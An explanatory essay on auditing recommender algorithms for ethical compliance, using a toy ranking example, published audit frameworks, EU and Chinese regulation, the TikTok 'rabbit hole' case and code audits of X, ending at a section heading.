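# Auditing recommender algorithms for ethical compliance before and after deployment

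## What a recommender does and what an audit can examine

A recommender selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, products or advertisements, for each user. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, and they suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon. Companies use them because there is far more material than anyone has time for. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) cites Instagram's figure that by 2016, before the company introduced its ranking algorithm, users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds. When people miss that much, the order of a feed determines much of what they see.

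An ethical audit checks a recommender against a stated moral or legal standard. The standard might be a company's promise about child safety, a law against discrimination, or the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess risks, reduce them and undergo yearly independent audits. A recommender has many parts, and what auditors can find out depends heavily on which of them they examine.

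### From catalogue to feed

In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warn against speaking of "the" algorithm. YouTube alone recommends videos on its homepage, in search, through autoplay, beside the current video and in Shorts. Each of these is a separate product with its own team and objectives, but most such products work through roughly the same stages.

The system first collects candidates. Scoring every item on a platform for every visitor would take too long, so quick, rough methods cut the catalogue down to a few hundred items. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports about 1,700 for X. Platforms usually run several of these methods side by side. On YouTube, for example, one method finds videos on the same topic as the current one, and another finds videos that people often watch together with it.

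Filters remove items that the user should not see or has no use for, such as prohibited material, duplicates, and posts from blocked accounts. Filtering can happen at more than one point. Moderation software may stop a video at upload, before it becomes a candidate, or may label it "borderline" so that later stages rank it lower.

A trained model then predicts whether this user would like, share or comment on each remaining item, or watch it to the end. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reduces the task to asking how similar users engaged with similar posts. Most of the evidence is past behaviour. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on over half a million videos. The numbers the model learns from this data are called its parameters, and nobody sets them by hand. The predictions for any one person are not very good. On most platforms users engage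 with fewer than 1% of the posts they are shown, and even on TikTok they engage with only a little over 5%.

The recommender then orders items by their ranking score. This score is usually a weighted sum, in which the system multiplies the probability of each action by a ranking weight and adds up the results. People set the ranking weights, and so decide how much a share counts compared with a like. X (2026) describes its own score this way, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports.

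Sorting by score alone tends to fill a feed with one or two favourite accounts, so re-ranking spreads out authors and topics. Companies also bring in other aims at this stage, and *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists fairness and monetisation among them.

Finally, the user watches, skips or shares, and the system records that response as training data. This data is biased in two ways. It covers only items the recommender showed, which is why many systems deliberately show some unfamiliar ones. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, so a click on the first item is weaker evidence of interest than a click on the sixth.

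Not every recommender has all these stages. At the streaming service Yandex Music, a single generative model replaced more than 15 candidate generators, a pre-ranker and a final ranker, which *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports increased active users by 1.41%. Generative models more often serve as the candidate-collecting stage of an ordinary pipeline, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), so auditors should still expect a staged design.

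When a recommender has several stages, they interact, which makes it hard to tell which part caused a result. In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a film recommender with nine candidate sources and asked why *Mary Poppins* had missed one user's top ten. Seven sources had found the film, and the ranker had put it 15th. Switching off one of the other two sources changed nothing, and switching off three others still left the film out. Switching off all four moved it to sixth, because the first source had been helping rival films. Across 258,809 such cases, switching off one component at a time found at most 7.45% of the components that could make the difference in some such combination. These experiments used public datasets, and a live platform may behave differently. Even so, an auditor who switches off one part and leaves the later stages as they were is measuring a system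 that no platform runs.

### A feed with two videos

A toy example makes the role of the ranking weights easier to see. Suppose that a video feed has two candidates left for some user, a cooking video and a video that promotes extreme dieting. It orders them by

score = P(like) + w × P(share)

where P(like) and P(share) are the predicted probabilities that the user likes or shares the video, and w is a ranking weight.

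| Video | P(like) | P(share) | Score if w = 4 | Score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Extreme dieting | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Changing w from 4 to 1 puts the cooking video first instead of the dieting video, even though the code and the model's predictions stay the same. The order switches at w = 4/3, where the two scores are equal.

Facebook once made a change of this kind. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay, drawing on leaked documents, recounts that from 2018 Facebook's formula counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful content, and in 2020 it cut the weight by 95%, to 1.5. In the toy feed, the dieting video ranks first with either weight, by 0.135 to 0.130 with the lower one. Facebook's real formula had more terms,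 so this result doesn't show what the cut did on the platform. The size of a change to a weight is a poor guide to its consequences, which depend on the predictions that the weight multiplies.

A change in the predictions can also reverse the order. If w stays at 4 but retraining on newer data lowers the model's estimate of P(share) for the dieting video from 0.05 to below 0.03, the cooking video ranks above it, even though no one has made a decision about either video.

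### The objects of an audit

An auditor of the toy feed could therefore examine quite different things.

| Object | In the toy feed | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | "Help people find videos they enjoy" | Whether the aim is acceptable, and whether rewarding shares serves it |
| Code | The line that computes P(like) + w × P(share) | Whether the software follows its specification |
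| Ranking weights | w = 4 | Which actions the company rewards, and how much |
| Training data | Past likes and shares | Whose behaviour the model learned from |
| Model parameters | The learned numbers behind 0.06 and 0.05 | How the predictions arise, where anyone can work that out |
| Outputs | The dieting video in first place | What users get, and which users get it |
| Effects on people | A viewer who starts to skip meals | Whether recommendations change what people believe, feel or do |

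The first few software rows list separate things, and having the code does not mean having all of them. In X's published code, for example, Bekavac and Mayer found that all 30 ranking weights default to zero; the company sets the real values elsewhere. Model parameters pose their own difficulty, opacity, which means that people cannot work out why a system produced its output even when they have access to the system.

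An auditor's level of access determines which rows they can examine. *Access Denied* (2025) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only query the system and study its outputs. Grey-box access covers some of the inner workings, and white-box access covers the whole model, including its parameters. All three levels describe access to software, and none guarantees access to the people around it. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* argues that auditors also need to know what management wanted the system to optimise, who can override it, and what happens when staff raise concerns. In the toy feed, an auditor with white-box access can learn that w is 4 but may still not know why somebody chose that value.

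### Standard, evidence, auditor, conclusion

Many different activities are called audits. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, quoted in the same German Marshall Fund paper, defines an audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, standards or specifications. An audit therefore needs a standard, relevant evidence, an auditor, and a conclusion about whether the system conforms.

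Standards cause the most trouble. No observation could settle whether a feed meets the aim "the feed should not endanger young people." An auditor has to turn that aim into an audit criterion, a statement precise enough that evidence can show whether a system meets it, such as "no extreme-dieting video appears in the first ten places for users under 18." A criterion always leaves out part of the aim, since a feed could meet this one and still harm teenagers in another way, but working without a criterion is worse. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four British regulators, concludes that an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but not assurance. It is also not enough for a company to pass a standard it wrote itself. The German Marshall Fund paper reports that Google once submitted a privacy assessment that suggested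 perfect compliance for a period in which several courts had ruled against its services.

The criterion also determines what counts as evidence. To check the sentence about the first ten places, an auditor needs records of what under-18s saw, which the source code doesn't contain.

The conclusion should be dated because the system may change after the audit. The regulators point out that companies retrain some models weekly or even daily, after which earlier measurements may no longer hold. Companies can also change ranking weights. Twitter had already updated its published weights once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute published a second Narayanan essay, *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, in 2023. In the toy feed, an auditor would find the cooking video in first place with w = 1, but that finding would no longer hold if someone changed w to 4.

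Auditors can be internal, commissioned or independent. Internal auditors work for the company. They have the most access and can stop a bad design before release, but outsiders have little reason to trust their findings. Commissioned auditors are outsiders whom the company pays under a contract and usually allows to see internal material. Independent auditors, such as academics, journalists and regulators, have no such contract. Their findings are the easiest to trust, but all except regulators usually have to rely on public data.

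An auditor commissioned by a company can still criticize it. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit, led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. It dealt mostly with company policy rather than algorithms. The final report, in 2020, found that some of Facebook's decisions were "significant setbacks for civil rights". But the audit had no benchmark fixed in advance and no means of enforcement, and the company's chief operating officer said that Facebook would not make every change the auditors called for. The German Marshall Fund paper discusses the case under the risk of "audit-washing", where a company gains credit for having had an audit, whatever the audit found or changed.

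The German Marshall Fund paper describes the yearly audits under the DSA as third-party, meaning independent. Meßmer and Degeling classify them as second-party, because the platforms choose and pay the auditors. Meßmer and Degeling are right on the definitions above, and the law uses "independent" to describe how the auditor should behave, not who pays.

### Mittelstadt's three kinds of audit

In *Auditing for Transparency in Content Personalization Systems* (2016), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt made an early attempt to sort audits by what they investigate. He argued that citizens may have a political right to know how personalised feeds shape public debate, and that audits are one way to honour that right. In his scheme, functionality auditing lets people predict what a system will do with new inputs and explain why it decided as it did. Code auditing examines the system's code, and impact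 auditing investigates the types, severity and prevalence of the effects of its outputs.

These three kinds match the main methods of auditing recommenders fairly well, except for ethical review, which assesses purpose, design and foreseeable harm before anyone builds or changes a system. It doesn't clearly fit any of the three, since there may not yet be an algorithm to audit. The British regulators' own classification fits better. Besides "technical" audits of data and code and "empirical" audits of inputs and outputs, it includes "governance" audits, which are checks on whether an organisation has the right policies and followed them, and this category covers impact assessments.

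Code auditing, which checks source code, settings and written rules against a specification, applies directly to recommenders. Mittelstadt expected only modest results from it. Large teams build these programs over years, and working out the logic can take more effort and expertise than auditors have. Some bias also appears only once the program processes particular data. In the toy feed, for example, the line of code contains nothing about dieting.

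Functionality auditing corresponds most closely to tests before release, in which auditors give the system new inputs and check the results. Mittelstadt divides the checks during development into three: whether the algorithm is mathematically correct, whether the code implements it faithfully, and whether the configuration suits the task and gives accurate results. With w = 4 and accurate predictions, the toy feed could pass all three and still put extreme dieting at the top, because none of them tests whether the ranking is ethical. The other half of functionality auditing is explaining why the model predicted 0.05, which opacity makes difficult.

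Impact auditing covers most of what auditors do after release. Mittelstadt explains that it is needed because users don't notice when a feed leaves out a better video, whereas a driver knows something is wrong when the engine won't start. So auditors collect outputs on a larger scale, for instance by asking users to share what they see or by running sock-puppet accounts, which imitate users to record what the recommender shows them. They also need a baseline, an alternative feed or distribution to compare the results with, because, as Mittelstadt notes, personalised content cannot count as biased without some knowledge of what else was available. Even with a baseline, auditors cannot tell from the outputs alone what caused them. The same dieting video could rank first because w is high, because the model overestimates sharing, or because the candidate stage found no cooking videos.

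His category of impact also combines two things that need different evidence. An output audit measures what a recommender shows, and to whom. An effect study measures how recommendations change what people believe, feel or do. If the dieting video tops the feeds of a thousand teenagers, an output audit can establish that from records of their feeds. To learn whether any of them eats less because of it, someone has to find out how they would have eaten with a different feed. Meßmer and Degeling likewise insist that proving harmful content spreads on a platform does not establish that it damaged anyone's mental health.

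## Ethical review before a recommender is built or changed

Ethical review takes place before the feed is running, when nobody can yet record what it shows or how it affects people. Reviewers therefore have to work from plans, documents and experience with similar systems. A review ends in a decision to proceed, change the plan or stop. A good review also sets criteria that later auditors can check.

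### Reviewing a change to the toy feed

Suppose the toy feed runs with w = 1, and the product team wants to raise w to 4 because shares bring in new users.

The reviewers first separate the purpose from the objective. The stated purpose is to help people find videos they enjoy. The software ranks videos by the objective, P(like) + w × P(share), but people also share videos that shock or worry them. The team wants the change for growth, which isn't part of the stated purpose. The change may still be acceptable, but the team now has to defend growth as an aim.

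Reviewers next identify the groups that the recommender could affect. Meßmer and Degeling advise including people who have never used the platform, since it can harm them too. The toy feed affects its viewers, the people who make cooking and dieting videos, and the friends who receive videos from viewers. In *The algorithm audit*, Brown, Davidovic and Hasan add that one algorithm can affect members of the same group very differently. Among people with digital passports, for example, those who wear a hijab may face threats that others don't. For the toy feed, reviewers need to consider a 15-year-old who has begun to eat less separately from other teenagers.

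The reviewers then ask how the change could hurt each group. Engineers can say which videos would rise in the ranking, but a clinician who treats eating disorders can better judge how those videos might affect someone.

Each serious harm needs a criterion, which defines what to measure, and a threshold, which sets how much is too much. Brown and colleagues discuss tenant-screening software that automatically rejects every application below some score. They want auditors to find out how the score was chosen and justified, and to test whether a small change in it would affect some social groups more than others. Reviewers of a feed should be able to justify their thresholds too. If they allow two extreme-dieting videos in every 50, they should be able to explain why they didn't choose one or five. They should also set the threshold before they see any results, because afterwards they may be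 tempted to pick a number that the system already meets.

The review ends with a decision on whether to build or change the recommender. Someone must have the power to stop the project, because otherwise the review can only produce advice on how to go ahead.

### The interest-metric matrix

The hardest part of an ethical review is turning a principle that everyone accepts into a criterion that someone can check. Brown and colleagues propose a matrix for doing this, which they designed for algorithms of every kind. They define an ethical audit as an assessment of an algorithm's negative impact on people's rights and interests, and of the features or situations that cause that impact.

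Reviewers first establish who uses the algorithm, what they believe it is for, what happens to its outputs, and how often it changes. They then list every interest that the algorithm might plausibly threaten. Separately, they score the algorithm on 13 metrics, which fall under bias, effectiveness, transparency, direct impacts, and security and access. Finally, they judge how much a poor score on each metric would threaten each interest. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary program that grades students' essays.

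| Student's interest | Relevance of societal bias | Relevance of transparency about data |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low | High |
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium |

The bottom right cell is medium because the program might go on learning from students' essays, which could compound any bias.

Each cell pairs the score on a metric with the metric's relevance to an interest. Reviewers look for poor scores with high relevance. If the essay program scores badly on transparency about data, they flag the student's privacy. The response depends on who wanted the audit. A regulator would look only at interests that it has legal power to protect, while a company managing its risks would want an explanation of every flagged pair. Brown and colleagues also want reviewers to judge relevance from the context, as independently of the scores as possible. Different people can then score the metrics and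 judge their relevance, and they are more likely to notice if they have counted one problem twice.

None of the 13 metrics in the matrix describes a sequence of outputs, which leaves a gap when the system under review is a recommender. A feed could be accurate, stable, unbiased, transparent and secure, and still show a teenager one dieting video after another. Accuracy may even make this worse, since a model that is good at predicting what she will watch can show her more of it. Brown and colleagues call their framework a sketch, so reviewers are free to add a metric for repetition, but the standard list includes no reminder to do so.

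### From "do not harm vulnerable users" to a number

Meßmer and Degeling's method for auditing recommenders starts from concrete stories about harm. Its four steps are planning, defining scenarios, measuring and evaluating. The toy feed illustrates these steps, starting from the principle "do not harm vulnerable users."

In the planning step, the reviewers learn what the company optimises, who uses the product and which features make recommendations. They also recruit people to take part in the audit. Meßmer and Degeling want every audit to include affected groups, users, civil society organisations and researchers, whoever leads it. For the toy feed, the reviewers might recruit teenagers who have had eating disorders, a clinician and someone who makes videos about recovery, alongside the engineers.

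The group then breaks the principle into scenarios by answering five questions.

| Question | Answer for the toy feed |
|---|---|
| Who is affected? | An individual viewer |
| What characterises this person? | Aged 15, has started to eat less |
| What is the harm? | Extreme-dieting videos arrive again and again |
| How is the platform involved? | The ranking score would count a predicted share four times as much as a predicted like |
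| What is the wider impact? | More eating disorders among teenagers |

"Vulnerable" and "harm" now refer to something an auditor can look for. One principle usually yields several scenarios, and they can conflict. In a second scenario, a woman posts about her recovery from an eating disorder, and a filter meant for dieting videos hides her posts from the people they could help.

There are always more scenarios than the group has time to examine, so it has to rank them. A common approach multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity. Meßmer and Degeling reject this because nobody can determine such probabilities objectively, and they think it could be "borderline cynical" to put a number on damage to someone's self-esteem. Instead, they sort scenarios into high and normal priority according to how many people the harm affects, whether it is reversible, what remedies exist and what the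 platform already does about it. A scenario in which a young adult swallows a fake medicine promoted by a recommender is a high priority, even if this happens to few people. Adverts that make insecure users feel worse about their bodies are usually a normal priority, because other media carry them too. The ranking of these adverts is doubtful, since a personalised feed can repeat a message far more often than a magazine can.

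For the measuring step, the group needs a criterion, such as "In any 50 consecutive recommendations to a user under 18, at most two videos promote extreme dieting." People who label videos then need a definition of "promote extreme dieting" that they can apply consistently, and the group needs to account for users who lie about their age. Before the change goes live, the team can only estimate the count, for instance by re-ranking old sessions, running a simulation or conducting a small trial.

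A limit on w would be much easier to check, but it would fail for the people the principle was meant to protect. Reviewers might refuse any value above 1 because the order of the two toy videos switches at w = 4/3, but that switching point was calculated for one user. For a teenager who is already drawn to dieting videos, the model might put P(share) for the dieting video at 0.08 instead of 0.05, which lowers her switching point to w = 2/3. At w = 1, which the limit allows, the dieting video would score 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14 and rank above the cooking video, which scores 0.12.

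In the evaluation step, the group compares the measurements with the criterion. Suppose that the re-ranked sessions contain up to nine dieting videos in 50 with w = 4, and up to four with w = 1. Both the proposal and the current feed would fail the criterion, so rejecting the proposal would not be enough. The team would need another fix, such as a cap on repeated themes when it re-ranks the feed.

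After such a fix, auditors should measure the videos themselves, not a convenient proxy. Meßmer and Degeling describe a platform that bans certain hashtags about self-harm. An audit that counted those hashtags would show an improvement, even though users might just have moved to new ones.

### Forbidden acts, limited outputs and limited effects

The criterion about 50 recommendations limits what the feed shows. Reviewers could also prohibit certain actions by the company or limit what happens to users. For the toy feed, criteria of each kind might read as follows.

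| What the criterion controls | Example |
|---|---|
| An act | The system does not infer any user's state of health |
| A distribution of outputs | In any week, at most 5% of the videos shown to under-18s promote extreme dieting |
| An effect | Under-18s with this feed skip no more meals than similar under-18s with a baseline feed |

A feed can meet one of these criteria and break another. The toy feed's formula predicts only likes and shares, so the feed appears to infer nothing about health. With w = 4, it meets the first criterion but may well break the second if the dieting video tops most teenagers' feeds.

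Meeting the second doesn't guarantee the third. If 1,000 teenagers each see 100 videos a week, a 5% limit allows 5,000 dieting videos among the 100,000 they see in total. Those could be spread evenly, five to each teenager, or 50 teenagers could see nothing else all week. A limit for each user would rule out the uneven split, but even five videos might be too many for someone who has just recovered.

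A feed with 8% dieting videos breaks the second criterion, but it can still meet the third if its viewers find the videos absurd or if the baseline feed is just as bad. A company could also meet the second and third criteria but break the first, by inferring from viewing habits which teenagers have an eating disorder and hiding dieting videos from them.

This last case divides people who judge acts by duty from those who judge them by consequences. On a duty-based view, such as Immanuel Kant's, some acts are wrong even when they would do good, and secretly diagnosing teenagers could be one of them. On a consequence-based view, such as Jeremy Bentham's, an act is right if its results are better than those of the alternatives, so the company should make the diagnosis if it prevents illness and leads to nothing worse. A criterion that forbids an act suits the duty-based view, while one that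 limits an effect suits the consequence-based view. A limit on outputs can suit either, since somebody might want women and men to see the same job adverts because it will lead to fairer hiring, or because people deserve equal treatment even if none of them applies.

Results-based and duty-based views overlap in practice. Someone who cares only about results may still support a flat ban on inferring users' health, because companies would abuse any exception, and duty-based theories can include a duty to protect children. But reviewers who write only one kind of criterion favor one view over the other, perhaps without noticing.

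A forbidden act should block a recommender however well it scores elsewhere, and both published methods have trouble with this. Brown and colleagues use a matrix that grades threats to interests. They admit that violations of legal rights "do not fit neatly" into their framework, though they include them to catch the most blatant abuses. Meßmer and Degeling have no low-priority category because they hold that threats to fundamental rights should never have low priority, but auditors using their scheme must still divide their time among rights.

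### Who settles disagreements about values

If two reviewers agree on what the hidden diagnosis would achieve but disagree about whether it is acceptable, more evidence won't settle the matter. Brown and colleagues set aside the question of who should carry out audits. Meßmer and Degeling want a broad group, which will notice more harms than a narrow one, but they offer no rule for resolving disagreements among its members, so someone with authority has to decide.

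Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out the best-known framework for internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). The audit runs alongside development and has five stages. In scoping, auditors look at the system's intended use and likely social impact. In mapping, they identify who is building it and who will be affected. They then collect the documents that developers should have produced, such as descriptions of the training data and of the model's intended use. In testing, they look for failures and rank them by likelihood and severity, the kind of calculation that Meßmer and Degeling reject. In reflection, they compare the results with what they expected and plan how to reduce the risks.

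Each stage leaves a written record, so a later reader can trace who knew what. The framework's weakness is that auditors judge the system against the organisation's own principles. If the company behind the toy feed put growth first in its principles, an honest internal audit could approve w = 4.

Legislators can take some of these decisions away from companies, as the DSA does for platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess their risks every year and before they introduce functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; fundamental rights; democratic processes and public security; and public health, minors, mental well-being and gender-based violence. Platforms must consider how the design of their recommenders influences these risks, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable,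 proportionate and effective measures against any they find. Independent auditors check compliance afterwards.

The duty to assess before a launch depends on what counts as "critical." A new feed would probably qualify. It is less clear whether raising a ranking weight from 1 to 4 would, though Facebook's experience with its reshare weight suggests that such a change can matter just as much.

China requires ethics review more directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China's provisions on recommendation algorithms, *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), took effect on 1 March 2022, and China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) lists them as valid. In DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, Article 7 requires providers to set up systems for "technology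 ethics review," among other things. China Briefing's *China’s Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1* explains that Article 8 also requires them to review their algorithms, models and data regularly.

The penalties are light. According to Digital Policy Alert's copy of the text, authorities can issue warnings and order corrections where no other law sets a penalty. For serious or uncorrected breaches, they can suspend updates and impose fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. By comparison, fines under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's yearly global revenue.

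China's general rules on ethics review, the *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), make each organisation, companies included, responsible for its own reviews. An organisation that works on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches ethically sensitive areas. Newer interim measures deal with AI in particular. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains that they combine review and expert reassessment with service centres that help companies identify risks, so a company can buy in some of its ethical expertise. The measures' title refers to AI activities in general, not to recommenders. The Internet Society of China, an industry body, has published a specification for recommenders, the *Management Specification for Recommendation Algorithms of Internet Platform Enterprises* (2025).

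The two legal systems also give reviewers different values to apply. The aims in the first article of the Chinese provisions include promoting core socialist values and protecting national security, as well as citizens' rights. The DSA refers to fundamental rights and democratic processes. A political video could therefore count as a risk to reduce under one law and as speech to protect under the other. Such laws set outer limits but leave many choices open, such as whether to infer people's health in order to protect them. When reviewers face these choices, they should at least record who disagreed, who decided and on what grounds, so that outsiders can challenge the decision.

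### The dispute over TikTok's "rabbit holes"

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced preliminary findings that TikTok had breached Articles 34 and 35. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can harm people, especially minors and vulnerable adults, when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image.

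*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's risk assessment for 2025, in which the company uses the term "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing may damage well-being even if every video follows the rules. The dispute is about what TikTok did once it knew this.

The assessment gives a single set of ratings to a broad category that includes rabbit holes, extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates the severity as medium-high, the probability as likely, and the risk remaining after TikTok's safeguards as medium. The main safeguard against repetition is a "dispersion" model, which is supposed to break up runs of similar videos, but the assessment does not state how many similar videos in a row are too many. TikTok "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information," which gives people outside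 the company no threshold to check.

Isola also finds that the evidence for the medium rating doesn't measure dispersion. TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. In the toy feed, this would mean defending the ranking of a permitted dieting video by counting the forbidden ones that moderators had deleted.

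The Commission's own evidence is harder to assess because outside researchers can't repeat its tests. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, and said they didn't need the exact algorithm. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. TikTok may examine the evidence, but the officials are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them.

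TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" in a statement quoted in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026), and said they distort its architecture and its commitment to safety. It also said it has a strong record of protecting its community and gives users direct control over what they see, but it didn't identify a specific error in the findings. TikTok can still reply in full before the Commission makes a final decision.

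The public evidence supports the case against TikTok's risk assessment better than the case that its feed causes harm, because an analysis of videos shows only what the feed recommends. Article 34 requires a platform to assess a risk properly, and an assessment can fail that requirement even if the harm never occurs. TikTok's own report is enough to support Isola's point about removals.

The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly, to stop relying on viewing time, and to make its controls easier to reach. Officials also told reporters that the case had inspired part of the proposed KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Like many criteria that forbid an act, this one could be met without much change in the outcome. The toy feed would fail because it relies solely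 on engagement whatever the value of w. If the company added up to 0.05 points for a match with a user's stated interests, it could argue that it complied, but with w = 4 the dieting video leads by 0.08 and would still come first.

Two other preliminary findings in 2026 concern addictive design. In February the Commission criticised TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommender. In July it accused Meta of failing to limit the risks of features designed to keep people on Facebook and Instagram (AFP, *EU tells Meta to change Facebook, Instagram's 'addictive design'*, 2026). Officials distinguish the November case from those about scrolling and notifications because it concerns the choice of videos itself.

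### How far to trust a review

Some of a recommender's effects appear only once people use it. In 2016 Facebook added emoji reactions, including an angry face, to its like button and began to count them five times as much as a like. Critics said this spread misinformation and violent content. Facebook eventually reversed the change, and Meßmer and Degeling report that users then received less problematic content. A reviewer in 2016 could have guessed that people react angrily to false stories, but could hardly have predicted how often they would do so, or how publishers would respond once angry reactions helped their posts spread.

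A trial can supply some of this knowledge, but then the trial itself needs a review. According to Martin, an internal TikTok document showed that the company had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This does not establish whether the changes would have saved him. The consequence-based argument for a control group is that it lets a company learn whether a safeguard works, while the duty-based objection is that the people in the group never agreed to go without the safeguard.

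Reviewers also tend to depend on the developer. Meßmer and Degeling accept that doubts about the independence of internal audits will remain, but suggest that a documented process can reduce them. The Chinese rules require ethics review to be independent, yet they also make the organisation under review provide the committee's staff, offices and money. Such a committee can still do careful work, but it is unlikely to stop a profitable product often.

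Vague principles make this worse. A dependent reviewer applying "do not harm vulnerable users" can nearly always find a reading that the product satisfies. A threshold such as "at most two in any 50" is much harder to reinterpret, which is the best argument for setting criteria and thresholds early, even when the numbers are partly guesswork. Reviewers can revise a bad threshold once they have data.

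Defenders of ethical review can also reply that reviewers don't have to predict every effect of an objective to reject it. In the toy feed, they can see that a higher reward for shares serves growth rather than enjoyment without knowing how many teenagers would skip meals. Objecting is also easiest at the planning stage. TikTok built a feed that optimises for daily users and time spent in the app, and the Commission is now asking it to stop relying on viewing time, after very large numbers of people have used it for years. Reviewers could have raised the same objection before TikTok built the feed.

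## Checking the code and the rules written into it

The rule that reviewers agree on can change when engineers build it into the recommender. A code audit can catch such changes. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, lists code audits first among six methods that a regulator could use to inspect a platform. Companies rarely let outsiders read their code. The main exception is X, formerly Twitter, which published parts of its recommender in 2023 and again in January, May and August 2026.

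### Following a rule into the software

Suppose the company behind the toy feed adopts the guideline "We do not recommend extreme-dieting videos to minors." A classifier gives every video a dieting label between 0 and 1, and another model estimates each user's age. An auditor can trace the guideline through four further forms.

| Form of the rule | In the toy feed | A mistake the auditor might find |
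|---|---|---|
| Guideline | "We do not recommend extreme-dieting videos to minors" | Nobody has defined "extreme dieting" |
| Specification | If the estimated age is under 18 and the label is at least 0.7, remove the video | It covers the main feed but not autoplay |
| Code | A filter that tests both conditions | An account with no age estimate counts as an adult |
| Settings | Filter on, threshold 0.7 | Someone typed 0.97 |
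| Running version | The software on the servers today | A tenth of users are in an experiment without the filter |

The auditor compares each form with the one before it. The first comparison needs people who know what the guideline was for, because the auditor cannot tell from the software whether someone left out autoplay on purpose or forgot it.

Mittelstadt's three checks cover the middle of this chain. To check the definition, the auditor tries to prove that no video meeting both conditions can reach a minor. The proof is easy if the filter is the last step, but it fails if the company inserts promoted videos afterwards. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of X's August code, found a similar late step in X's feed, where the software that places adverts can reorder posts after the ranker has finished. It also found that X keeps up to 750 scored posts for three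 minutes and can reuse them when someone refreshes the feed, skipping the normal retrieval and scoring. An auditor would have to show that a rule holds for both reused and newly retrieved posts.

To check the implementation, the auditor reads the filter's code and tests edge cases, such as a user who turns 18 today, a label of exactly 0.7, or a video that the classifier hasn't processed yet. The configuration check covers the threshold and the on-off switch. Mittelstadt also asks whether the configured system gives accurate results, which the auditor can't determine just by reading the code and settings.

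### A correct rule with imperfect inputs

Even if the auditor finds no mistake in the table, the rule still relies on two estimates. Suppose the label catches 90% of extreme-dieting videos, age detection catches 80% of minors, and without the rule the feed would show such videos to minors 10,000 times. The filter stops a showing only when both estimates are right. If the errors are independent, it stops 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of these showings and lets 2,800 through.

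| | Label catches the video | Label misses the video |
|---|---|---|
| **System recognises the minor** | 7,200 stopped | 800 shown |
| **System takes the minor for an adult** | 1,800 shown | 200 shown |

With perfect labels, 2,000 showings would still get through, but with perfect age detection only 1,000 would, so the company should work on age detection first. The labeling and age-detection errors may not be independent. In total, 3,000 showings would get through if the errors never coincided, and 2,000 if every missed video went to a teenager whose age the system had also missed.

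The total also doesn't show who sees the videos. Suppose 1,000 minors would each have seen ten without the rule. The system recognises 800 of them as minors, and they see one each on average. It doesn't apply the rule to the other 200, so they see all ten. A fifth of the minors therefore get 2,000 of the 2,800 showings, and some of them are probably teenagers who lied about their age.

The 90% figure also leaves out harmless videos that are labeled by mistake, such as those about recovery, and a lower threshold would mislabel more of them. X faces the same trade-off with spam and handles it with two sets of rules. JOPR counts 26 checks that X applies to recommended posts but drops when the viewer follows the author. Some of these checks are classifiers tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. A post can therefore disappear from strangers' feeds but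 stay in followers' feeds.

An auditor can learn all of this about X's rules from the code, but not how often the classifiers are right. Measuring that requires a sample of posts labelled by hand.

### Twitter's release in 2023

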